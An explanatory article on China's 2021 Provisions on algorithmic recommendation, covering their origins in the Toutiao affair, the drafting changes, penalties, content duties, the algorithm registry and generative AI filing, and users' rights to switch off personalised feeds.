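# China's 2021 Provisions on Algorithmic Recommendation

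## Where the Provisions came from, whom they bind and what penalties they carry

The Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation for Internet Information Services (the Provisions) are a Chinese government rule on how online services use algorithms to rank, recommend, filter and dispatch. Four agencies signed them on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. Their 35 articles cover news feeds, search results, trending lists, online prices and the orders that apps assign to couriers. Companies must promote some kinds of content and suppress others, and the more influential services must file details of their algorithms with the state. Users gain a few rights over what they see.

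A recommendation algorithm is a program that picks what each user sees, and in what order. A short-video app may hold millions of clips but shows only one at a time. The program records what each person watches and for how long, which accounts they follow and which links they click. It uses that record to estimate how likely the person is to watch each candidate clip, ranks the candidates and plays the top one. It then adds whatever the person does next to the record. No editor chooses the clip, and two people who open the app at the same time see different things.

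The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) led the drafting of the Provisions. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Matt Sheehan, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the CAC as a powerful internet regulator that belongs to the Communist Party's bureaucracy and also has an identity within the government. The CAC has focused mainly on online content since its founding in 2014, but it has also taken on cybersecurity and data policy.

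The CAC and its co-signers issued the Provisions as a departmental rule. Such rules, made by individual ministries and agencies, rank below both statutes from the National People's Congress and administrative regulations from the State Council (China's cabinet), and this low rank helps explain the Provisions' penalties. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, provides the full English text in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Article 1 bases the Provisions on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) and a State Council regulation on internet information services. Under Article 2, any statute or State Council regulation that provides otherwise prevails.

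### The Toutiao affair

Regulatory interest in recommendation algorithms began with the news app Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), which ByteDance created in 2012. The app gave each reader a personal stream of stories, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. In December of that year, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* in an interview that Toutiao was a neutral platform whose algorithm matched people with whatever interested them, vulgar or not. He said that he did not want to teach users values, and that Toutiao was not a media company and did not need an editor-in-chief.

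The timing was poor because Xi Jinping had demanded earlier in 2016 that official media serve the party. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the party's flagship newspaper, ran an editorial that did not name Toutiao but directly rebutted Zhang, arguing that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. From 18 to 20 September 2017 the paper's website published three more attacks on consecutive days. The first blamed algorithms for the spread of vulgar content. The second accused them of shutting readers in an "information cocoon", where other viewpoints never reach them. The third dealt with copyright and ended by calling on the government to improve its regulations.

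Officials then moved from criticism to punishment. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers over vulgar content and a missing news permit. Two days later the app replaced its "Society" channel with one devoted to party-approved news. In January 2018 a Toutiao engineer explained at a public event how the algorithm worked, but further penalties soon followed. In April the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned a joke-sharing app also owned by ByteDance. Zhang apologised and promised to bring his algorithms into line with national values.

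Some of the complaints were well founded. State television had exposed dubious medical advertisements on Toutiao, and an employee of a different news app told Sheehan that his team put more sexual content into feeds whenever monthly user numbers dipped. But Sheehan finds that the main motive was control over which stories gained prominence. Since 1949 the party had been able to hold a person responsible for that choice, and with Toutiao there was no such person. His account fits the later Provisions well, since a rule aimed only at bad advertisements and pornography would not need to regulate what appears on the front page.

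### From the 2019 rules to the final text

The download block punished ByteDance but did not settle what would make an algorithm lawful. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee, which drafted a self-discipline pledge and technical requirements for news recommendation. Two sets of binding rules followed late that year. One, on audiovisual services, banned the use of deep learning to make fake news. The other, on the "online information content ecosystem", required providers to use their algorithms to present content it classed as positive, resist content it classed as negative and keep out illegal content. It also required providers to respect users' right to choose, but did not explain what that right involved.

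In December 2020 the party's Central Committee issued an outline for legal work up to 2025, which included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a long list of internet topics that needed legal rules. The CAC published its draft of the Provisions on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September.

Sheehan argues that mid-level officials, scholars, journalists and company policy staff did most to shape the Provisions, while Xi and other leaders set a general direction. More than a hundred outside experts may see a single regulation of this kind, and some of them draft parts of it. His best evidence is that advisers to the drafters told him a magazine exposé on food couriers had prompted the Provisions' article on gig workers. The content clauses, however, grew out of the *People's Daily* campaign, and the mandate to legislate came from the Central Committee, though Sheehan sees that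 mandate as a success for the CAC's own lobbying. His account holds best for the clauses on workers and competition, which have little to do with the party's original worry.

DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) is an English translation of the draft, so readers can see how four months of consultation changed it.

| Matter | Draft, August 2021 | Final text, December 2021 |
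|---|---|---|
| Regulators | CAC and its local offices | CAC coordinates; telecommunications, police and market regulators share supervision |
| User tags | No tags from unlawful or harmful keywords; no discriminatory or biased tags | No tags from unlawful or harmful keywords |
| News | No separate article | Permit required; no synthetic fake news (Article 13) |
| Competition | A clause against self-preferencing and improper competition | An article against monopoly and unreasonable restrictions on other providers (Article 15) |
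| Older users | No separate article | Services suited to their needs, and action against fraud (Article 19) |
| Decisions with a major effect on users | Users may demand an explanation and a remedy | Providers must explain and bear liability "according to the law" |
| Highest fine | 30,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |

Three other agencies signed the final text with the CAC: the police ministry; the industry ministry, which oversees telecommunications; and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the competition and consumer authority. SAMR probably added the monopoly article. Graham Webster, who compared the two versions for DigiChina, and Sheehan both infer this, and SAMR was campaigning against the large platforms at the time.

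User tags are labels, such as an inferred interest, that a service attaches to a person and uses to choose what to show them. The draft's ban on discriminatory tags was left out of the final Provisions, for reasons not given in the published texts. The Provisions still forbid unreasonable price differences, but no specific clause now stops a service from sorting users by sex or home province and showing them different job advertisements. The draft would also have let users revise their tags, while the final text lets them only select or delete them.

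### Five types of algorithm

Article 2 applies to anyone who uses "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide internet information services in mainland China. It lists five types of algorithm:

- generative or synthetic algorithms, which produce text, images, sound or video;
- personalised recommendation, as in a news or short-video feed;
- ranking and selection, as in trending lists and editors' picks;
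- search and filtering, which determines the results a query returns;
- dispatching and decision-making, as when a delivery app assigns orders to couriers.

The list ends with "and other such", so it is not exhaustive. "Recommendation" therefore means much more here than in ordinary speech. For example, the Provisions cover an algorithm that sends orders to couriers, even though this isn't recommendation in the usual sense.

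The Provisions never mention "artificial intelligence", as Sheehan points out; the drafters saw themselves as regulating the internet. But the Provisions covered generative algorithms, eleven months before the release of ChatGPT. Article 9 requires a provider that finds unlabelled synthetic content to label it before passing it on. China's July 2023 rules for generative AI refer developers to the filing duties already in the Provisions and in a companion regulation on synthetic media. Chinese lawyers now count the Provisions as AI law. Xie, Ren and Zhou's *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (2026), a survey from the law firm Han Kun, lists them first among AI rules.

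### Fines and referrals

Breaches are penalised in one of two ways, depending on the article. Under Article 31, regulators can themselves impose penalties for breaches of the rules on internal safety systems, addictive models, labelling, user tags, fake accounts and manipulated rankings, disclosure, the option to turn recommendations off, complaints and the filing of algorithms. They first issue a warning or a public criticism and set a deadline for correction. Only if the provider refuses, or the circumstances are grave, do they suspend the service's information updates and add a fine of between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. If a statute or State Council regulation already sets a penalty for the conduct, that penalty applies instead.

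Even the maximum fine of 100,000 yuan is tiny beside the revenue of the companies concerned. Meituan, the largest food-delivery platform, reported revenue of about 179 billion yuan for 2021, or 100,000 yuan roughly every 18 seconds. Suspension of updates is a more serious threat, because a news or video app that cannot post anything new soon loses its audience.

Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, criticised the small fines early, in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021). Later writers sometimes repeat his figure of 30,000 yuan, but that was the maximum in the draft. He traced it to a 1996 limit on the fines that ministries may set in their own rules, and he expected the amounts to rise because the legislature had just revised the law on administrative penalties. The final text more than tripled the maximum, but the fines remained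 disproportionately small.

Under Article 32, regulators deal with the remaining breaches "according to the provisions of relevant laws", administrative regulations and departmental rules. This covers the articles on minors, older people, workers, prices, monopoly, news, security assessments and the promotion of mainstream values, and the Provisions set no fine for breaching any of them. An official who finds that a delivery platform has ignored the article on workers must look for another law or rule that penalises the same conduct, and if there is none, the duty is hard to enforce.

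When another law covers the breach, a company's fine can far exceed the 100,000 yuan ceiling in Article 31. Article 66 of the PIPL allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or five per cent of the previous year's turnover for serious breaches. *The Changed and the Unchanged in the Cybersecurity Law*, by the legal commentator Fang Yu, reports that amendments to that law in force since 1 January 2026 raised the top fine for operators of critical infrastructure from one million to ten million yuan. They also increased the liability of platforms that fail to police content or cooperate with regulators.

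The draft left penalties for failing to let users turn off algorithmic recommendations to other laws, but the final text made this failure subject to the Provisions' own fines. The final text also moved the duty to fill front pages and trending lists with mainstream content out of the Provisions' own fines and left its penalties to other laws.

### Companies and the state

The Provisions bind online services but not the government's own use of algorithms. Creemers noticed this limit in the draft, and the final text kept it. He saw the same pattern in the PIPL and other recent legislation, which gave consumers and employees stronger rights against companies but carefully avoided giving citizens strong, enforceable rights against the state. Sheehan reached much the same view three years later. He thinks the protection from companies is meaningful, and he adds that this arrangement is simply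 how things are in China, though many foreigners see it as a contradiction that defeats the purpose.

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, made a different case for the Provisions in *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, an explanation it published in March 2022. It calls them the world's first specific legal norms for recommendation algorithms. It names discrimination, opaque "black boxes" and information cocoons as problems that worry every country, and it offers four principles: combining ethics with law, sharing governance among state, firms, industry bodies and citizens, grading algorithms by risk, and giving security and development equal weight. It says services able to sway public opinion carry extra duties because they pose risks to national security.

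These two accounts barely conflict, because the official one describes the state only as a supervisor of algorithms, never as a user that might itself need supervision. The text of the Provisions supports Creemers. It requires officials to keep secrets they learn during inspections and to handle complaints promptly, but no article gives citizens grounds to object to what the state has told a platform to promote.

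### The 2026 overhaul of the parent regulation

The State Council regulation named in Article 1, in force since 2000, is being revised. On 3 July 2026 the CAC (2026) opened a second public consultation on a new draft, with comments due by 2 August. According to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026), the draft would expand the regulation from 27 articles to 94 and incorporate duties now spread across dozens of narrower rules, including those on recommendation algorithms.

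*CAC Again Seeks Comments on Internet Information Services* (2026), a summary by the business outlet Yicai, describes a new section of the draft on "intelligent information services". It would bar companies from forcing users to accept such services and from using algorithms to disrupt online opinion or evade supervision, and would require platforms to do more to protect workers. The Provisions ban only providers from rigging rankings and trending lists, and Article 26 of the draft would extend that ban to every organisation and individual. Serious offenders would go on a blacklist that could bar them from the industry. In *New Draft Measures Open for Comment* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told CCTV News that the blacklist would stop violators from returning through a new company.

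None of this amends the Provisions. The summary mentions no repeal, and a consultation draft has no legal force. If adopted, however, the draft would become a State Council regulation, and such regulations take precedence over the Provisions on both substance and penalties. Several of the Provisions' duties would then appear in a higher-ranking regulation, and the 100,000 yuan ceiling would no longer apply wherever that regulation set its own penalty for the same conduct.

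## Public opinion attributes, control of rankings and the algorithm registry

During the Toutiao affair, the *People's Daily* insisted that an algorithmic news feed still needs an editor-in-chief. Article 11 of the Provisions makes something close to that a legal duty. Providers must "vigorously present" information that fits "mainstream value orientations" in the most visible places: front pages, hot-search lists, selected topics, rankings and pop-up windows. They must also set up a mechanism for manual intervention so that staff can override the algorithm there. A hot-search list ranks the topics that people are looking up most. Unlike a personal feed, it shows everyone much the same thing, so it is valuable to anyone who wants to promote or bury a topic.

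Article 6 requires providers to uphold mainstream values, which the Provisions never define, and to spread "positive energy", a party phrase for uplifting and loyal content. Under Article 9, a provider must keep a database of features for identifying unlawful and harmful material. When it finds unlawful material, it must stop the transmission, delete the item, keep a record and report to the authorities. Article 10 extends this control to user profiles. If someone keeps watching clips about illegal gambling, for example, the app may not record gambling as an interest and serve more of it. Article 13 requires a permit for any service that carries news and restricts that news to outlets on the state's approved list.

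Article 12 only encourages. It recommends breaking up runs of similar items and making the rules of ranking easier to understand. (DigiChina's translation also has "content de-weighting" here, but the Chinese term, *quchong*, means removing duplicates.)

Article 14 prohibits companies from doing for their own purposes much of what Article 11 requires them to do for the state. They may not use algorithms to fake accounts, likes or comments. They also may not block information, over-recommend it, manipulate rankings or control hot searches in order to influence public opinion or evade supervision. An employee who moves a story about a national achievement up the list is therefore complying with Article 11, while one who moves a story about the company's own scandal down the list is breaching Article 14. Both are adjusting rankings, and the text gives no test for telling their purposes apart,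 so the judgement is left to regulators.

Commenting on the draft, Creemers saw it as a third kind of content control, alongside censorship, which removes information, and propaganda, which supplies it. The rules govern how services present and prioritise what remains. He thought the internet had made this necessary, because selection matters more when information is abundant. He called the draft the CAC's first comprehensive effort of this kind. Sheehan notes a more limited precedent in the 2019 rules on the content ecosystem, which required platforms to intervene manually in hot topics and top searches. Creemers also warned against reading the rules as purely political, because he saw in them a paternalism about the morality of online services that is largely absent in Europe and the United States.

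### Services that can shape opinion or move people

The content duties apply to every provider, but only services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" must file their algorithms and carry out a security assessment. The Provisions do not define this phrase. Its definition comes from security assessment rules that the CAC issued in November 2018, which Creemers (2018) translated for DigiChina in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China*.

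Article 2 of the 2018 rules lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, chat groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming, information sharing and mini-apps. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or that can move people to engage in particular activities. Read literally, this second category is broad enough to include a shopping site with a review section or a map that lets people comment on restaurants.

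A company carries out the assessment itself or hires someone to do it. The 2018 rules list eight matters to examine:

- whether it has enough security staff and content checkers;
- how it verifies users' real identities and keeps their registration details;
- how it logs accounts, times of use, network addresses, device details and what users post;
- how it guards against unlawful and harmful content, down to nicknames and the names of chat groups;
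- how it protects personal data, stops harmful information spreading and avoids "losing control over social mobilization";
- how it handles complaints;
- how it gives the CAC's offices technical and data support;
- how it gives the same support to the police and state security bodies.

David Bandurski of the China Media Project, a research group, concluded in 2018 that "security" here meant political security. He thought the risk came from internet users themselves, and that the party wanted to avoid being caught off guard by new technology, as it had been by Weibo and WeChat. He says the rules were not an attempt to make the internet safer for users through measures like data protection. This slightly overstates the case, because data protection is on the list, but it is only part of one of the eight items, and the logging and identity checks make users easier to trace.

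Creemers pointed out that the 2018 rules made companies inspect themselves more but put no new limits on what people may post. The rules let companies choose the method, so that regulators could compare different solutions and see which worked.

### From launch to filing number

A hypothetical short-video app called Lantern would clearly have public opinion attributes, because short video is on the 2018 list.

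Before launch, Lantern assesses itself on the eight points and submits a report to the local CAC office and police through a national online platform. Officials review the report on paper. They can order a new assessment if they find the report deficient, and can inspect the company's premises. The 2018 rules set no deadline for the review and do not require the company to wait for a reply.

Once Lantern opens to the public, it has 10 working days to file its algorithm in the CAC's algorithm registry. Under Article 24, the filing must include the provider's name, the form of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the company proposes to publish. The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to decide. Under Article 25, it must accept a complete filing, issue a number and publish the entry, or refuse an incomplete one and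 explain why. Lantern could therefore run lawfully for 40 working days, or about eight weeks, before anyone ruled on its filing.

Once Lantern has a filing number, it must display the number prominently in the app with a link to the public entry (Article 26). It has 10 working days to report any change in the filed information, and 20 to cancel the filing if it shuts down. If officials find that Lantern filed false materials, they can cancel the filing under Article 33 and, in serious cases, suspend updates and impose a fine. If Lantern's audience grows so sharply that its influence on opinion changes, the 2018 rules require another security assessment within 30 working days.

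Article 23 also provides for grading services by their influence on public opinion, content type, number of users, data importance and degree of interference in user behavior. Creemers compared this with China's existing tiers for securing computer networks, under which more important systems face stricter duties.

In practice, the opinion test covered much more than social media. Sheehan reports that the first filings included search filters and apps that recommend parenting tips. The food-delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me filed too. An algorithm that assigns orders to couriers doesn't obviously shape public opinion, but regulators may have taken "mobilisation" literally, since delivery apps move large numbers of people around a city. Sheehan also found that many companies were confused about the scope, and some may have filed to be safe.

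### What the registry reveals

The CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that most public entries were a single page with six short answers. Some companies had filed the very algorithms they use to find and remove illegal content. Weibo's entry for its hot-search list amounts to this:

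hotness = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed this. The formula does not show how Weibo measures each kind of popularity, over what period, or how it sets the coefficient. It also has no term for the manual intervention that Article 11 requires, so it cannot show whether a topic reached the top because people were searching for it or because an employee put it there.

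Companies give the regulator more information than the registry publishes. Sheehan and Du studied the registry's user manual, which anyone could download, and found screenshots of forms whose completed versions are not public. On one form, companies must list the name and source of every dataset used to train the algorithm, whether open-source or built by the company, and state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. On another, they must upload their security self-assessment as a PDF. Sheehan later wrote that the self-assessment probably follows the 2018 assessment rules, and that the CAC withholds the fuller filings to protect trade secrets. The manual also lists sections on "algorithm strategy" and risk prevention, but does not show the questions in them.

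Sheehan and Du concluded that filing apparently does not give the state direct access to the algorithms or their source code, though some commentators had assumed it did. The manual is decent evidence for this conclusion, but not conclusive, because it leaves out some pages.

Officials may not have learned much at first, even from the private filings. Sheehan and Du doubted that the CAC had the expertise to understand them, and cited a press account of a meeting where ByteDance staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. A harder problem is that developers themselves often cannot explain why a deep-learning system makes a particular choice. Sheehan and Du still thought the registry was worth building from the state's point of view, because the CAC could learn from it what it did not know and use it as a framework for demanding more. Early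 controls on the internet had also been clumsy before they were tightened and became effective.

They compared the filings with model cards, short documents in which developers describe a machine-learning model's intended uses, data and limitations. Both cover training data and sensitive information. But model cards also report performance, often by demographic group so that readers can look for bias, whereas the registry is mainly about security and does not invite citizens to judge bias. The public and the government also see different versions of a filing, while experts and laypeople read the same model card.

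The registry idea has several possible sources. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for one in 2016, after a student died following treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Liu argued that without a registry nobody could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its results for money. While the Provisions were being drafted, an expert pointed the CAC to New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies. Sheehan, who reports both, does not claim either was decisive. The New York entries look similar to China's, but that directory lets citizens check on their government, while China's covers companies. A simpler explanation is that Chinese authorities have long kept registers of everything from construction projects to the colour of cars, and the CAC had already set one up for blockchain services in 2019.

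### Synthetic media and generative AI

Later regulations reused both the opinion test and the registry. The CAC's provisions on "deep synthesis", meaning the use of algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound and video, took effect in January 2023. They extended filing to companies that supply the technology as well as those that offer it to the public. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and once for its business products.

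Article 17 of the July 2023 generative AI measures applies the same public opinion test. It requires developers whose services meet the test to complete a security assessment and to file under the Provisions, and it does not set out a new procedure.

Newer rules have begun to set numerical thresholds for security assessments. Under the July 2026 rules on AI companions, which simulate a human personality in continuing emotional exchanges, a provider must submit an assessment once it has one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Xie, Ren and Zhou. The 2018 rules made a marked increase in users a trigger but gave no figure. Separately, the ethics-review rules of March 2026 exempt some high-risk AI projects from a further expert check if they have already completed a filing that included ethics review.

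### Registration or licence

Scholars disagree about whether China now has a registration system for generative AI, which records what companies are doing, or a licensing system, which lets the state stop them from starting. Sheehan argues that regulators began treating registration more like licensing in 2023, by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many AI firms need only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch.

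*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise, describes two parallel filing procedures. It draws on official documents and on interviews, conducted between April and June 2024, with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The original algorithm filing was still fairly easy and largely a formality, but the authorities had added a separate model filing for public-facing generative AI. For this second filing, companies gave officials test accounts, lists of blocked keywords and sets of test questions, and sometimes retrained the model several times before the CAC was satisfied.

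A lighter procedure now exists for apps that merely call on a model someone else has filed. The three compare as follows.

| Procedure | What it covers | Timing | Official check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Services with public opinion attributes that use recommendation or synthesis algorithms | Within 10 working days after launch | Whether the materials are complete |
| Model filing | Public-facing generative AI services | Before launch | Documents and tests of the model itself |
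| App registration | Apps and functions that call a filed model directly | Before going online | Local CAC office handles the registration |

Sheehan has the better case on model filing, because a regulator that only kept records would not need the pass marks in the draft technical standard of October 2023, which he cites. The draft required less than 4 per cent objectionable content in each training dataset and acceptable answers to more than 90 per cent of sensitive prompts. *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* (2026), an article in *Wired*, reports that local offices forward applications to the central CAC for final approval and that developers must show how their products avoid 31 categories of risk. Even the light procedure involves permission, since the CAC's Beijing office writes in its *Announcement on Registered Generative AI Services* (2026) that registration allows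 apps "to go online and provide services".

The legal text still supports Zhang's reading. The 2023 measures require filing and assessment but create no licence of their own, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first" and that law-making might follow. Companies also never formally fail, but they may spend a long time adjusting their models and trying again. By August 2024, 190 models had registered, but the CAC publishes only successes, so it is unclear how many others were stuck. The news outlet 36Kr had counted 305 Chinese models that May, of which about 45 per cent had registered. The remainder cannot all be counted as failures, because universities and research institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.

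The dispute is partly about the word "registration", which covers all of these procedures. For a news feed or a hot-search list, Articles 24 and 25 still describe a record made after launch, and Bit Wise's lawyers described it the same way. For a new public chatbot, registration is effectively a licence, because the state can keep the product offline until it approves of the chatbot's answers.

### The registry in 2026

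By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed model filing and local offices had registered 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the totals had reached 1,245 and 955, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). That was an increase of 497 services and 520 apps in ten months, compared with 446 and 330 in all of 2025. The additions in September and October included three services that run on the phone itself and one AI companion.

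Deep synthesis algorithms have their own lists, and the CAC published the nineteenth batch on 30 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's running timeline, *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. The consultancy Trivium combined these lists with the model filings in a dataset that held 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies in April 2025, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found that state-affiliated bodies had registered about 22 per cent of the tools and foreign companies 0.5 per cent. These figures cover only generative AI, so they do not show how many feeds, rankings and dispatch systems companies have filed, which are the systems the Provisions created the registry for.

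Officials have tried to speed up filing as it has spread. In February 2026 Beijing's city government announced that it had cut the average filing time for large models to two months, with one-on-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had 216 filed models by then. Apps already online must now display the name of the model they use and its filing number, or the app's own "launch number", prominently or on the product's details page.

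On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced the original algorithm filing system with a single system for algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and blockchain. The 2019 blockchain registry also closed that day. The public can search the new system by company, filing name or number.

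## Users' rights to switch off recommendations, and the ban on addictive design

The state receives most of the detail in the algorithm registry, but Articles 16, 17 and 22 of the Provisions are for app users. Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app and the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, is a good example because its feed relies heavily on personalisation.

Under Article 16, Douyin must tell users clearly that an algorithm picks their videos and publish the algorithm's basic principles, purposes and main workings. Article 17 requires it to let users opt out of personalised recommendations, and choose or delete the user tags used for them. A user tagged "fishing", for example, should be able to remove that tag. If an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights and interests, Douyin must provide an explanation. Article 22 requires a convenient channel for complaints, with a clear procedure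 and a time limit for replies. Douyin chooses the time limit, since the Provisions set no maximum.

### A choice that belongs to the provider

Article 17 requires providers to offer users either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendation, and lets the provider choose which. If Douyin offers the untargeted option, it stops using the history of users who select it, but an algorithm can still rank videos for them by general popularity. If it offers the switch-off instead, it must stop recommending videos to users who select it, which leaves them with search and the accounts they follow.

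The Provisions require providers to let users either switch off algorithmic recommendations or opt out of recommendations based on their personal characteristics. Creemers told Kevin Schoenmakers in *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms* (2021) that he expected news apps to need pages with no algorithm behind them, but the Provisions allow apps to offer the second option instead. Douyin does this. *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) describes its "one-click disable" function, which stops only the recommendations that draw on personal factors.

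Article 24 of the PIPL contains the same "or". The EU's Digital Services Act does not.

| | Provisions, Article 17 | PIPL, Article 24 | Digital Services Act, Article 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | All providers | Anyone who pushes information or marketing to people through automated decisions | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| What they must offer | An untargeted option, or a convenient switch-off | An untargeted option, or a convenient way to refuse | At least one option without profiling for each recommender system |
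| Major decisions about a person | Provider must explain "according to the law" | Person may demand an explanation and refuse a purely automated decision | Not covered |

The PIPL therefore restores part of what users lost when the final Provisions dropped the draft's right to demand an explanation. Creemers said a company could not deny service to someone who switched the algorithm off. The Provisions don't say this, but Article 16 of the PIPL forbids companies to refuse service to people who withhold consent, unless the service needs the data.

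China considered making personalisation opt-in. The Taipei Times (2021) reported in November that a CAC draft would require apps to get explicit consent before personalising anything. The State Council's final regulation on network data, in force since January 2025, kept the opt-out, but it requires platforms that push content to provide an off switch for personalised recommendations that is easy to understand, find and use. For those platforms, it now matters less that the 2021 Provisions let them choose between offering untargeted recommendations and letting users switch recommendations off.

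### Tags, explanations and hidden switches

Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that these rights would do much on an app like Douyin. In comments for DigiChina on the draft provisions, she wrote that explicit tags are only a small part of what drives the feed. Which videos a person watches, and for how long, matter at least as much, and Douyin would struggle to display all that concisely. TikTok already let users download their data, but as a spreadsheet with thousands of rows.

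Deleting the tag "fishing" does not delete the record of fifty fishing videos watched to the end, but other controls can act on the feed more directly. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok using test accounts, found that the feed responded to both deliberate signals and passive ones such as watch time. The most effective deliberate signal was marking a video "Not Interested", though TikTok puts that button where users are unlikely to look. Douyin may behave differently, but the audit suggests that a well-placed button would give users more control than a list of tags.

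Toner also thought the right to an explanation would be hard to enforce, because techniques for explaining algorithms were immature. Companies have mostly avoided this problem by explaining how their systems work in general. Diantao, Alibaba's livestream shopping app, publishes an algorithm notice listing the data it collects, such as browsing and search records. According to the notice, a model predicts what groups of people prefer, ranks streams accordingly, adjusts to feedback and mixes in other types of content. This is a reasonable answer to Article 16, but it would not help a user who wanted to know why a particular stream had appeared.

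Toner concluded that a Douyin user's only real option would probably be to turn personalisation off entirely, and she found it hard to imagine many people doing so. In an interview with Project Syndicate, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang also guessed that few would, because most people would not bother or would not know they could. Users' attitudes alone might suggest that more would opt out. Pandaily's *Some Chinese Apps Allow Users to Easily Close "Personalize Recommendations"* reported a Peking University survey in which 70 per cent of respondents worried that algorithms would illegally collect their preferences, and half wanted to escape from the internet and smartphones under the constraints of algorithms.

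Douyin, Baidu, Taobao and WeChat all let users switch off recommendations by mid-March 2022, according to TechNode's *Recommendation algorithms for Chinese apps can now be turned off* (2022). The evidence on how hard the switch is to find is mostly anecdotal and dates from the first weeks after the Provisions took effect. *Regulation on algorithms must have teeth*, a comment piece in the state newspaper China Daily, complained that most apps hid it deep in their privacy and advertising settings. Even Xiong Jie, an IT professional whose article CSIS translated as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, needed a fair amount of time to find the switches in several major apps. In Diantao, the switch is under settings, then privacy settings, then personalised recommendation. No good public data show how many people have switched off recommendations, or whether the setting lasts.

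Xiong also found that switching off recommendations could make a service much worse. After he did so on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, his selected feed showed no more than three new items a day, repeated old answers and never included anything from the site's list of popular topics. He suspected a deliberate "slowdown" to push users to turn recommendations back on. He could not prove the motive, but Zhihu clearly had popular material it could recommend without personal data. Article 17 sets no standard for the feed users get after switching off recommendations.

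If few people switch off recommendations, the reason may be the design of the switch rather than a love of personalisation. Zhang noted that when Apple prompted iPhone users with the chance to opt out of tracking, 84 per cent took it, though people may value a personalised video feed more than tracking by advertisers. Gao and colleagues designed a trial that would help settle the matter. They planned to tell some of 1,200 Douyin users that switching off can curb overuse, tell others that it can broaden their sources of information, and give a third group irrelevant text. Participants would upload screenshots of the setting, and the researchers would ask why some of them turned personalisation back on. The trial registry gives no results.

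### What happens without personalisation

The best measurements come from shopping. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Tianshu Sun and co-authors, reports an experiment with 555,800 Alibaba customers. For a randomly chosen group, the home page stopped using personal data, such as past searches and purchases, to recommend products. The control group's home page continued to use it.

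Clicks on recommended products fell by 75 per cent and the value of purchases by 81 per cent, according to a summary from USC Marshall (2023), the business school where Sun then taught. CKGSB (2024), the Beijing business school he later joined, adds that the number of different products recommended dropped from 4 million to about 280,000. A thousand products filled 90 per cent of the slots. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 54 per cent of their page views and 90 per cent of their sales by value, compared with 27 and 79 per cent for leading sellers. New customers, women and people from smaller cities and towns cut back most.

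These results explain why a platform might hide the switch, but they probably overstate how much Article 17 costs platforms. The customers in the test had not asked for an impersonal page, and people who choose one presumably mind it less. The customers could also still search for what they wanted, so the 81 per cent figure probably covers only sales through the home page. Alibaba also had little reason to perfect an impersonal algorithm for a test.

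The evidence on Douyin is thinner, and it points to a benefit for users. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports an experiment that paid people either to go without personalisation or to give up Douyin for four weeks. Those without personalisation used Douyin significantly less after the experiment ended and said they worked or studied more efficiently. Those who had given it up returned to their old habits and had worse mental health. The abstract gives no effect sizes. A trial registration by Gao (2022), *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*, which seems to describe the same experiment, planned for only about 75 people in each group. Its participants avoided personalisation by logging out of their accounts, which is a bigger step than switching off recommendations. *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, by Gao, Gao and colleagues, sets out a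 plan to repeat the test, starting in December 2024, with automatic login checks eight times a day.

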